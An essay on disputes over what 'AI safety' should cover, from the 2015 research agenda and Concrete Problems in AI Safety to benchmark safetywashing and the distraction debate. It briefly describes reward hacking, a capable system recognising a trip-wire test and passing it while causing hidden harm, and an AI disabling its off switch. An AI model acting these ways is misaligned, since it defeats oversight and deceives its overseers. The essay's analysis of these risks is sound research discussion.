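The objection is also about the name. If "AI safety" covers both unfair loans and human extinction, a donor who asks for more AI safety may get either. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on how to define the field, argues that a discipline's boundaries also affect whom the public treats as an expert and who gets to take part in political debate.

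### What the critics said, and when

The plainest statements of the objection came years after the letter. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a forum post apparently from October 2022, Soares said he preferred to describe his work as "alignment" and thought it was a mistake to call him a safety researcher. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) People could already build AI that would not destroy the world, he wrote, and the hard part was "creating a system that is safe and relevant". He thought researchers should drop the term "AI safety" if it led them to mistake this for the much easier job of building something safe but useless.

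Soares used Yudkowsky's definition of "safe," under which an AGI is safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. This is a far looser standard than regulators apply to cars or medicines. Soares thought that once researchers had met it with a system powerful enough to matter, they could lower the risk much further fairly easily. He also disliked the word "safety" because it suggested avoiding every risk, whereas he wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

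Yudkowsky made the complaint about names himself in March 2024. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quoted him as saying that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans were projects that needed different names. "Broadening definitions is usually foolish," he added, because different problems usually call for different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of FLI, which had organised the joint agenda nine years earlier, also wanted people to be more precise and to talk about deepfakes if they meant deepfakes.

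The breadth also raised a political worry. Someone who had attended a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti that a broad definition grouped content moderation with the risk of bioweapons. Conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI".

Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on AI bias were broadening the word on purpose, to kill off efforts against extinction. That can't be the whole explanation, because FLI was worried about extinction and had put jobs, privacy and liability beside superintelligence. David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, gave nearly the opposite explanation in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay online by May 2026. In his view, people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and broadened it to make their work respectable. If he is right, the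 critics were objecting to the results of their own community's strategy. But he offered this as his own reading, and his example was a paper from 2016.

Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, denied that anyone had broadened the term. She told Albergotti that safety work had always covered many issues and that the British government was changing the definition by narrowing it to technical problems with future systems. People in 2015 used the term both narrowly and broadly, so both sides have a precedent.

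### MIRI's reaction in 2015

MIRI made no such complaint when the letter came out. In the *February 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) told supporters about the letter and its citations of MIRI papers, and encouraged them to apply for Musk's funding.

MIRI won a $299,310 grant. Soares explained that $250,000 of this would pay for workshops and a few person-years of research over three years, on the open problems in MIRI's technical agenda. The rest went to AI Impacts, a project that uses historical data to study what advanced AI might do. MIRI was also to collaborate on two of the other large grants, including Evans's work on human preferences.

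MIRI got this money for research on superhuman AI, and didn't have to present it as a contribution to self-driving cars. In the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, the researchers compared their plan to build toy models of superhuman AI to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who produced a toy model of a multistage rocket in 1903, long before anyone could launch one. In the technical abstract in the institute's *2015 grant program*, they justified the project by citing the long-term half of the priorities document.

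MIRI credited Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference with increasing interest in its subject, and its summer 2015 fundraiser was its most successful yet. So breadth did not visibly hurt MIRI, which had the narrowest programme. By 2024, however, the label "AI safety" covered far more. Albergotti reported that the US government's new AI Safety Institute had a mandate ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

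### The case for working on present systems

Supporters of breadth can reply that present systems are the only ones anyone can experiment on, so they are the best available route to controlling stronger ones. Outsiders could also hardly tell whether direct work on superintelligence was succeeding. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so it arranged a review of five results that MIRI had chosen as among its best from 2015 and 2016. It gave MIRI $500,000 but expressed "strong reservations about MIRI's research".

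*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known example of a narrower alternative to the joint agenda. It covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed machine learning systems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy but left it out, keeping only the technical part of the joint agenda. They thought discussing superintelligence was unnecessary and could make the discussion too speculative, though they expected the problems to become more important as AI became more capable.

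They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

The first is *negative side effects*. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they couldn't list everything it might damage. They might instead penalise any difference between the room's present and initial states, but then the robot would also resist changes made by people. This hardly matters in a cleaning robot, but a far more capable system with the same penalty would have a reason to interfere with human activity generally. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but doing nothing can be dangerous if the robot is carrying something heavy.

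*Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the job. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its cameras, and one rewarded for using cleaning supplies can pour bleach down the drain. Designers can usually catch and fix this in a simple system. A more capable system has more ways to cheat, and if a person supplies the reward, the system may have an incentive to coerce that person.

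*Scalable oversight* deals with goals that take too much time or effort to check often. Someone who inspected the office for hours could judge the cleaning well, but nobody can do this for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a learning program is given its reward in only 10 percent of its attempts, to test whether it can still learn almost as quickly as usual. Oversight is even harder if a system does work that its supervisors cannot fully understand.

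*Safe exploration* means learning by trial and error without disaster. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways to mop, but not put a wet mop into a socket. Programmers can give a robot helicopter a fixed rule to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they are unlikely to think of a rule for every mistake that a system running a power grid could make.

The last problem is *distributional shift*, which occurs when a system operates in conditions unlike those in its training. A robot trained in factories may use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash a pet. One remedy is to weight each training example *x* by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀ is the distribution of training examples and *p*\* is the distribution of situations in actual use. If carpets make up 1 percent of the training examples but 50 percent of the floors in use, each carpet example counts 50 times. The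 result then depends on very few examples, and the method can't help with a surface missing from the training. It also assumes that the right way to treat a given surface hasn't changed. Nobody can test that without correct answers from the new setting, so the system may fail without warning.

All five problems occur in ordinary machine learning, and each could be much worse in a stronger system. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of tests in which simple programs move around a grid, made several of them easy to reproduce. The standard algorithms it evaluated learned to collect the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward did not capture what the designers wanted. Researchers can therefore study these failures long before anyone builds superintelligence, though a fix that works on a grid may not work elsewhere.

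Amodei and colleagues themselves described a method that might stop working as systems improve. Designers could leave a deliberate flaw in a system's environment as a trip wire, and shut the system down if it exploited the flaw. A sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and avoid it, passing the test just as a safe system would, while doing harm elsewhere that is harder to notice.

### Accidents outside the laboratory

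This case for present systems assumes that the five problems describe how those systems fail. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the problems with real deployments and concluded that the technical descriptions missed much of what had gone wrong.

They used cars as their example of safe exploration, because Uber and Tesla collected data on public roads to improve their software. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time. The investigators found that he had relied on it too heavily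 and had not understood its limits.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that exposed subscribers' private records and led to a lawsuit. They argued that in cases like this, the people who control a system may knowingly put their own goals ahead of other people's welfare. They also counted harms that happen before a system makes any decision, such as the exploitation of poorly paid workers who label its training data.

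They chose IBM's Watson as their case study for scalable oversight. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a Watson tool meant to advise doctors on treatment. Privacy laws prevented it from using patient records, so Watson relied on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new kind of cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Lung cancer guidelines changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

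Raji and Dobbe chose these cases themselves and described the work as an initial investigation, so it does not show how common such failures are. Some of the cases also fit the five problems only loosely. The cleaning robot with the wet mop would try risky actions to learn, but Uber's software was not doing that. Still, solving all five problems would not have made Uber's managers use the monitoring they already had. That lesson also applies to superintelligence, because even a perfect off switch would not help if nobody was paying attention.

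Dobbe (2025) made a related case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past disasters to recommend senior safety staff, rewards for habitual critics, and honest reviews of near misses. On this view, an organisation can improve safety but never completely solve it.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

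If ordinary research is passing as safety research, some measures of "safety" should turn out to measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers started with 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general capability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capabilities score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation in the benchmark scores because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

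Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and −100 percent means it is reversed. They adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They counted correlations below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

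| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers for experiments on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Freedom from stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
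| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely related to capability. Scores on most of these also rose with the computing power used in training, so a company could improve its safety results just by building a larger model. The negative figures are for problems that got worse as models became more capable.

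The results for calibration show how a safety measure can end up tracking capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But on the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, the first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the measure also rewards accuracy. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with only 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

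These findings support the suspicion that people can relabel ordinary progress as safety, but they don't show that near-term concerns are to blame. The three main bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability, while the tests of alignment and scalable oversight, two subjects favoured by people worried about superintelligence, had high ones. Excluding fairness from "AI safety" would have removed some of the measures that were easiest to distinguish from capability.

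With only 26 models, an estimated correlation of 33 percent could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about zero to above 60 percent, so the 40 percent threshold cannot reliably sort borderline cases. A high correlation also doesn't make a subject unimportant. Researchers use QuALITY's questions in experiments on whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, and a model's raw score on the questions doesn't measure that. But Ren and colleagues argued that current tests failed to separate oversight from ordinary accuracy.

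Ren and colleagues also set out the usual verbal arguments for and against most of the subjects they tested, and found that these arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would track capability. This casts doubt on FLI's priority rule, which made reviewers rely on such arguments. Their work does not support MIRI's approach either. They thought abstract theory could identify possible dangers, such as a system that resists correction, but called it counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research.

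### New names

Some researchers gave up on the term "AI safety" and looked for a narrower one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sets out an agenda for "existential safety", the prevention of human extinction, but presents many of its research directions as ways to pursue the broader priorities of Russell and colleagues. Krueger wrote that people promoted the new term specifically to counter the dilution of "AI safety". A fellow research director at the British institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher, so people in the field did draw the distinction.

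"Alignment" worked less well as a narrow name. In his 2021 thesis, Krueger considered it more specific to existential risk than "safety", but he later met a researcher who worked on "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Soares had already complained that the word was losing its meaning, and by 2024 common alignment benchmarks tested little more than whether people liked a model's answers. Yudkowsky and others also tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is hard to misunderstand but never caught on widely. Krueger reported another change of name, to "AI security", after the Trump administration and some technology companies associated "safety" with wokeness, much as people had feared in 2024.

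The critics were right that "AI safety" no longer identifies the problem they care about, but the meaning of "alignment" drifted in a similar way without a joint agenda. They were also right about relabelling, although it affected long-term topics at least as much as near-term ones. Their claim that solutions for weak systems will fail for strong ones remains largely untested. The benchmark results suggest only that some of today's problems will go away as models become more capable, while others will get worse. Nobody has shown that researchers would have done more work on superintelligence under a narrower name.

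## Why did critics concerned with present harms object?

People who worked on the harms of existing AI thought discussions of AI focused too much on superintelligence. Yudkowsky had nearly the opposite complaint, that "AI safety" had come to include too much concern with problems like unfair bank loans.

The critics had three main arguments. Many AI researchers said in 2015 and 2016 that superintelligence was too remote to study. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote about a problem the 2015 agenda had left out, discrimination by software already in use. Crawford also argued that fear of superintelligence was drawing attention away from such harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later turned this distraction argument into an attack on the ideas and funding behind attempts to build AGI.

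### Was it too early?

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) described a split among AI experts. Some wanted to act on superintelligence at once, even if it was centuries away, because it could kill everyone. Others dismissed the fear as "speculative and premature" and preferred to work on existing and near-future AI. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

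Critics argued that superintelligence might be so far away that research could wait, and that even if it was coming soon, researchers might have no way to prepare for machines whose design nobody knew. Russell and colleagues had answered the first point by citing Rutherford's mistake about nuclear energy and comparing the research to home insurance. They said less about the second, though they thought work on corrigible systems looked tractable.

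The problem of method was that nobody in 2015 could calculate the danger from superintelligence as physicists could for an earlier fear. Maciej Cegłowski opened his sceptical talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) with the physicists of 1945, who wondered whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. He called this a legitimate concern. They knew which reaction to worry about, the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, and how much energy it would release, so they could work out whether it would keep itself going.

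Superintelligence has not arrived, but confident claims that it is centuries away are now much harder to defend. By 2026 general-purpose AI systems could write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and no system came close to that in 2015.

Some critics still make a version of the claim. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites an AAAI survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't support the article's title, because a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect someone to invent a better method within a few years. The survey also predates much of the latest progress.

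The claim about method has held up better. Starting early was not futile, but some of the early work was about machines that nobody went on to build. MIRI's idealised agents, which reason by formal proof, have little in common with today's chatbots. Recent progress has come from deep learning, and Open Philanthropy had complained that too few of the winners in FLI's 2015 competition worked on it. Research on inferring what people want has proved more relevant, because companies now train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

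In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* in October 2016, Crawford and Calo identified a different weakness in the objection. They observed that many researchers who rejected the idea of a "technological singularity" because the field was too young still supported using relatively untested AI in hospitals, courts and other institutions. The field's immaturity was arguably also a reason not to use AI to advise judges.

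### The missing heading

The 2015 agenda has no heading for discrimination by algorithms. It mentions race, class and gender once, in an item on forecasting the labour market. Russell and colleagues were concerned there that automation could widen income gaps along those lines. That concern covers a clerk who loses her job to a machine, but not a woman whose job application a machine rejects because it learned from a company that had mostly hired men.

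Crawford and Calo's examples were mostly of this other sort. A 2013 study found that Google searches for first names common among black people were 25 percent more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record searches than searches for names associated with white people. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. Chicago's police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a study found that it drew more police attention to those people without reducing crime.

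The 2013 study was available to Russell and colleagues, but ProPublica published its investigation about five months after the final version of their paper. Russell and colleagues also wrote that their examples were by no means an exhaustive list. They had asked for advice from Calo, who knew the area. They thanked him for his feedback in the acknowledgements and cited his proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. The omission was therefore probably not deliberate, but a reader who used the agenda as a guide to near-term problems would still have missed one of the most important.

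Discrimination could partly come under the heading of validity, which is about systems that meet their formal requirements and still do something unwanted. Crawford and Calo described a program that predicted which patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. The program met the requirement to match the records, but this was the wrong requirement.

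An engineer who knew the validity section would recognise this failure and might correct the data. Crawford and Calo also wanted someone to examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that had shaped the records. They called this a "social-systems analysis", a study of a system's possible effects on everyone involved, at every stage from conception to regulation. For the Chicago program, it could mean comparing police data with residents' accounts of their neighbourhood. It would also mean asking whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

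A related complaint was that ethical puzzles in which a self-driving car must choose whom to harm gave little guidance on whether to invest in autonomous cars or public transport, how safe autonomous cars should be before they are allowed on the road, or how they would affect congestion. The agenda's question about self-driving cars, under machine ethics, is much like the puzzles these critics found too narrow.

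Crawford and Calo also thought that designers too often assumed a system would be built and only then asked how to build it well. The 2015 agenda mostly makes this assumption too. It raises the possibility of banning autonomous weapons, but not software that advises judges or predicts crime. Adding discrimination to the list would therefore have met only part of their objection.

### Crawford's distraction argument

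Crawford had made the distraction argument a few months earlier in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times essay. She wrote that warnings about the singularity from people such as Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. That fairly describes FLI's activities in 2015. She called the hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as sexism and racism in the algorithms that sort people and choose the advertisements they see.

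She also explained it in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already faced bias had more immediate threats to deal with.

In *Nature*, she and Calo applied the argument to researchers. They considered three common responses to worries about AI valuable but insufficient: following industry standards and the law, designing systems around their users' values, and conducting thought experiments. The robot apocalypse was their main example of a thought experiment, and they thought such hypothetical cases had dominated public debate. They cited Google's proposed "red button" for stopping an out-of-control AI system, along with its quick fix to software that had labelled a black couple as gorillas, as examples of companies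 doing the minimum to avoid scrutiny. People worried about superintelligence, however, considered building a reliable stop button one of the hardest problems in the field.

Crawford and Calo showed that there were serious harms and few agreed ways to study them. This is evidence that the harms were neglected, but not that concern about superintelligence drew resources away from them. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to research on superintelligence. If it would otherwise have funded research on biased hiring software, the grant has reduced the money available to study a present harm. If it would otherwise have funded research on pandemics, the hiring research would have been just as short of money without the grant. Crawford and Calo's request that funders invest much more in social-systems analysis makes sense in either case.

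Baum thought the groups concerned with near-term and long-term threats didn't have to compete. He suggested three changes that would help with both: the field should value benefit to society above technical achievement, researchers should work on unwanted side effects, and governments should strengthen their weak links with AI experts. His technical examples were a military drone that kills civilians and a stock-trading superintelligence that attacks people. The common ground is easier to see in these examples than in discrimination, where people often disagree about what a fair decision would be.

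### Gebru and Torres on the ideas and the money

The dispute became much more heated after FLI called for a pause in AI development in 2023. By then some critics had turned from the effects of the fear of superintelligence to its origins. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) connected the history of intelligence testing with eugenics and colonialism, and argued that people fear superintelligence partly because they equate intelligence with dominance.

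Gebru and Torres went much further in a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*. They argued that the ideas motivating much of the drive to build AGI have their roots in the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, summarises this claim in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. The rationalists here are the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong.

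Jaiswal (2025) set out the argument in more detail in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Since the 1990s, a second wave has hoped to achieve this within one generation through genetic engineering. Gebru and Torres argued that eugenicists first developed transhumanism and that the other six movements grew out of it or are closely tied to it. They also argued that the old discriminatory attitudes remain common in these movements, citing statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for Charles Murray, whom they associate with scientific racism.

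The argument about money is directly relevant to the 2015 agenda. Gebru and Torres named several current and former billionaires who had put tens of billions of dollars into these movements, which they said had motivated much AGI research. Their list includes Musk, who paid for most of FLI's competition; Tallinn, who helped fund the Puerto Rico conference; and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures helped create Open Philanthropy.

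Crawford had complained that fear of superintelligence drew attention away from present harms. Gebru and Torres thought that people who feared AGI and people who promised utopia from it were helping to cause those harms. They argued that both groups encouraged companies to race to build AGI by treating it as the most important thing in the world, and that the race consumed energy and produced systems nobody could test properly. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays on a set of X-rays, but no such set exists for a program that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore wanted researchers to build systems with well-defined uses.

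They also argued that the language of safety protects companies. A company that says it is saving humanity from AGI can call itself a safety organisation "while simultaneously creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". The way people talk about AI can also help to hide its harms. TIME's profile of Gebru described DAIR's research on the poorly paid workers the industry depends on, and quoted her as saying that people want to imagine "there are no humans involved".

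De, Lima and Zou (2026) found some support for the claim about language. They analysed how the wording of leading generative AI companies' public safety statements established authority and responsibility. They concluded that the statements strengthened the companies' legitimacy and made it seem normal to treat safety as a matter of experiment and anticipation. The study shows how companies present themselves in these statements, but not that a regulator or court excused a company because of them.

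Promises about AGI can serve the same purpose as fears about it. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said people need not worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. The charge of evading accountability fits his remark at least as well as it fits any warning about extinction, and a person could make such a remark without fearing superintelligence.

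### Replies to Gebru and Torres

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questioned whether the label is informative, objecting that Torres tends to treat everyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. An effective altruist may well accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. Some left-wing futurists complained that the label turned a complicated set of disagreements into a single conspiracy.

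Several of the labels do fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. Gebru and Torres acknowledged that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. They claimed that the ideas drive the race to build AGI, which could be true even if most of the engineers are unfamiliar with cosmism.

The label is less useful for predicting what people want to do about AI. The list of billionaires includes Tallinn, who has spent years warning about AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants companies to develop it faster. Torres has argued that the two camps have more or less identical visions of the future. Torres may be right, but the camps would give opposite advice to a legislator deciding whether to restrict AGI.

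This history also doesn't show that the fear of superintelligence is mistaken. Even if eugenicists developed transhumanism, a machine might still have an incentive to disable its off switch. The argument for that is about how a system selects its actions, and whether it is sound doesn't depend on who thought of it. The history is more relevant to whom people should trust with money and power, which was a large part of Gebru and Torres's point.

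In 2023 *Nature*'s editors made a different version of the distraction argument. They urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. They compared the talk to a magician's sleight of hand and said that it helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded CSER with Tallinn, argued in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the editors had ignored a basic rule of risk management: a bad enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The 2015 agenda's insurance argument relied on the same rule.

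Price gave the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real rate was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, he suggested the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

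*Nature* therefore needed very strong evidence to dismiss the danger, and Price doubted that it had any. One objection is that his rule would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a big enough disaster. He replied that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent.

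Like the insurance argument, Price's rule doesn't determine how much money or time to spend on preventing extinction, which is what the distraction argument is about. Price recognised that resources are limited and thought this a reason to work on near-term and long-term risks together, so that specialists would not duplicate each other's work. That would save some resources, but a foundation with two good proposals and only one grant left would still have to choose between them.

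### What happens to public concern?

People who make the distraction argument may be claiming that warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms, that they divert research money, or that they lead legislators to neglect those harms. Any of these claims could be true without the others. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a similar range of concerns, covering talent as well as funding and attention.

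Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

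Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic: AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

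Participants then rated various risks. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this might mix up two questions, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three ratings.

The table shows the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction they could expect three or four false positives at the usual 5 percent threshold even if the headlines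 had no effect.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
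| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks and in most cases did not make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm. Whatever they had read, participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated the potential impact of both about the same.

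The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose figures imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. The second experiment also differed in that half its participants were British and each participant rated only one statement of each type. A small loss of concern is therefore possible in some settings, but a large one looks unlikely.

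Supporters of work on existential risk welcomed the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went too far in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a newspaper that prints an article about extinction has less space for one about biased software. The control group had read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group doesn't show what happens when one story replaces the other. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. Gilardi himself concluded more mildly, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

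Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) gave another reason to doubt that concern about extinction crowds out everything else. They argued that messages about extinction had failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of them worked for campaigning or policy organisations, and their aim was to find effective messages. Discrimination, the harm Crawford began with, was not among their main examples, so public interest in present harms does not necessarily help the people she was worried about.

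### Research money

Ratings by members of the public are weak evidence about funding, because foundations, companies and governments decide where research money goes. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argued that too much goes to long-term concerns. It reported that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, more than 30 times Musk's 2015 gift. OpenAI had set up grants for research on the safety of superhuman AI. The UK's Alignment Project, backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, was looking for ways to control future systems because current methods were probably insufficient.

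These sums show that alignment has rich supporters. To show that it distracts from present harms, AlgorithmWatch would also need to know what the funders would have done with the money otherwise. Open Philanthropy took up AI in 2015 as part of its programme on global catastrophes, and without AI it might well have spent more on pandemics. Musk's money also paid for some research on present harms, and without it Roff might not have been able to do her work on weapons, or Asaro his on liability. AlgorithmWatch's argument is stronger for the public money in the Alignment Project, since a government's research budget also has to pay for work on privacy and discrimination.

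Roytburg and Miller's figures give a rough idea of whether researchers have abandoned present harms. They classified papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by the terms they contained, and counted 2,959 purely about ethics, 2,874 purely about safety, and 609 that mixed the two. Research on present harms had clearly not collapsed, but more authors wrote only on safety (9,634) than only on ethics (7,264). The count also includes two conferences on the social and ethical side of AI, and excludes work that researchers published elsewhere. Nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if fewer people had worried about superintelligence.

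Companies may also prefer alignment research because it can improve their products. Ren and colleagues' benchmark results suggest this, since general ability was more closely linked to alignment scores than to bias scores. If so, companies could give bias research less support for commercial reasons, even if nobody there feared extinction.

### Legislation

On legislation, critics have mostly pointed to companies' incentives. *AGI Hype*, an essay on why industry might welcome a focus on existential risk, compared laws aimed at AGI with laws aimed at narrow AI, meaning tools for well-defined tasks. If AGI never arrives, laws on narrow AI will limit what companies do with their products, while laws aimed only at AGI will leave them largely free. If AGI does arrive, laws on narrow AI will be obsolete, and it is unclear how either approach would affect the industry. A company that privately doubts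 AGI is coming therefore has a reason to encourage legislators to worry about it.

This shows why a company might want to distract legislators, but not that any company has succeeded. It also assumes that legislators must choose between addressing present harms and addressing long-term risks. A law on the most powerful models can bind companies long before anyone builds AGI, for example by requiring them to test those models or report accidents.

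The clearest early evidence, the White House's 2016 report, counts against the claim. In it, the technology committee put near-term concerns first. Crawford and Calo had themselves helped to organise the workshops behind the report.

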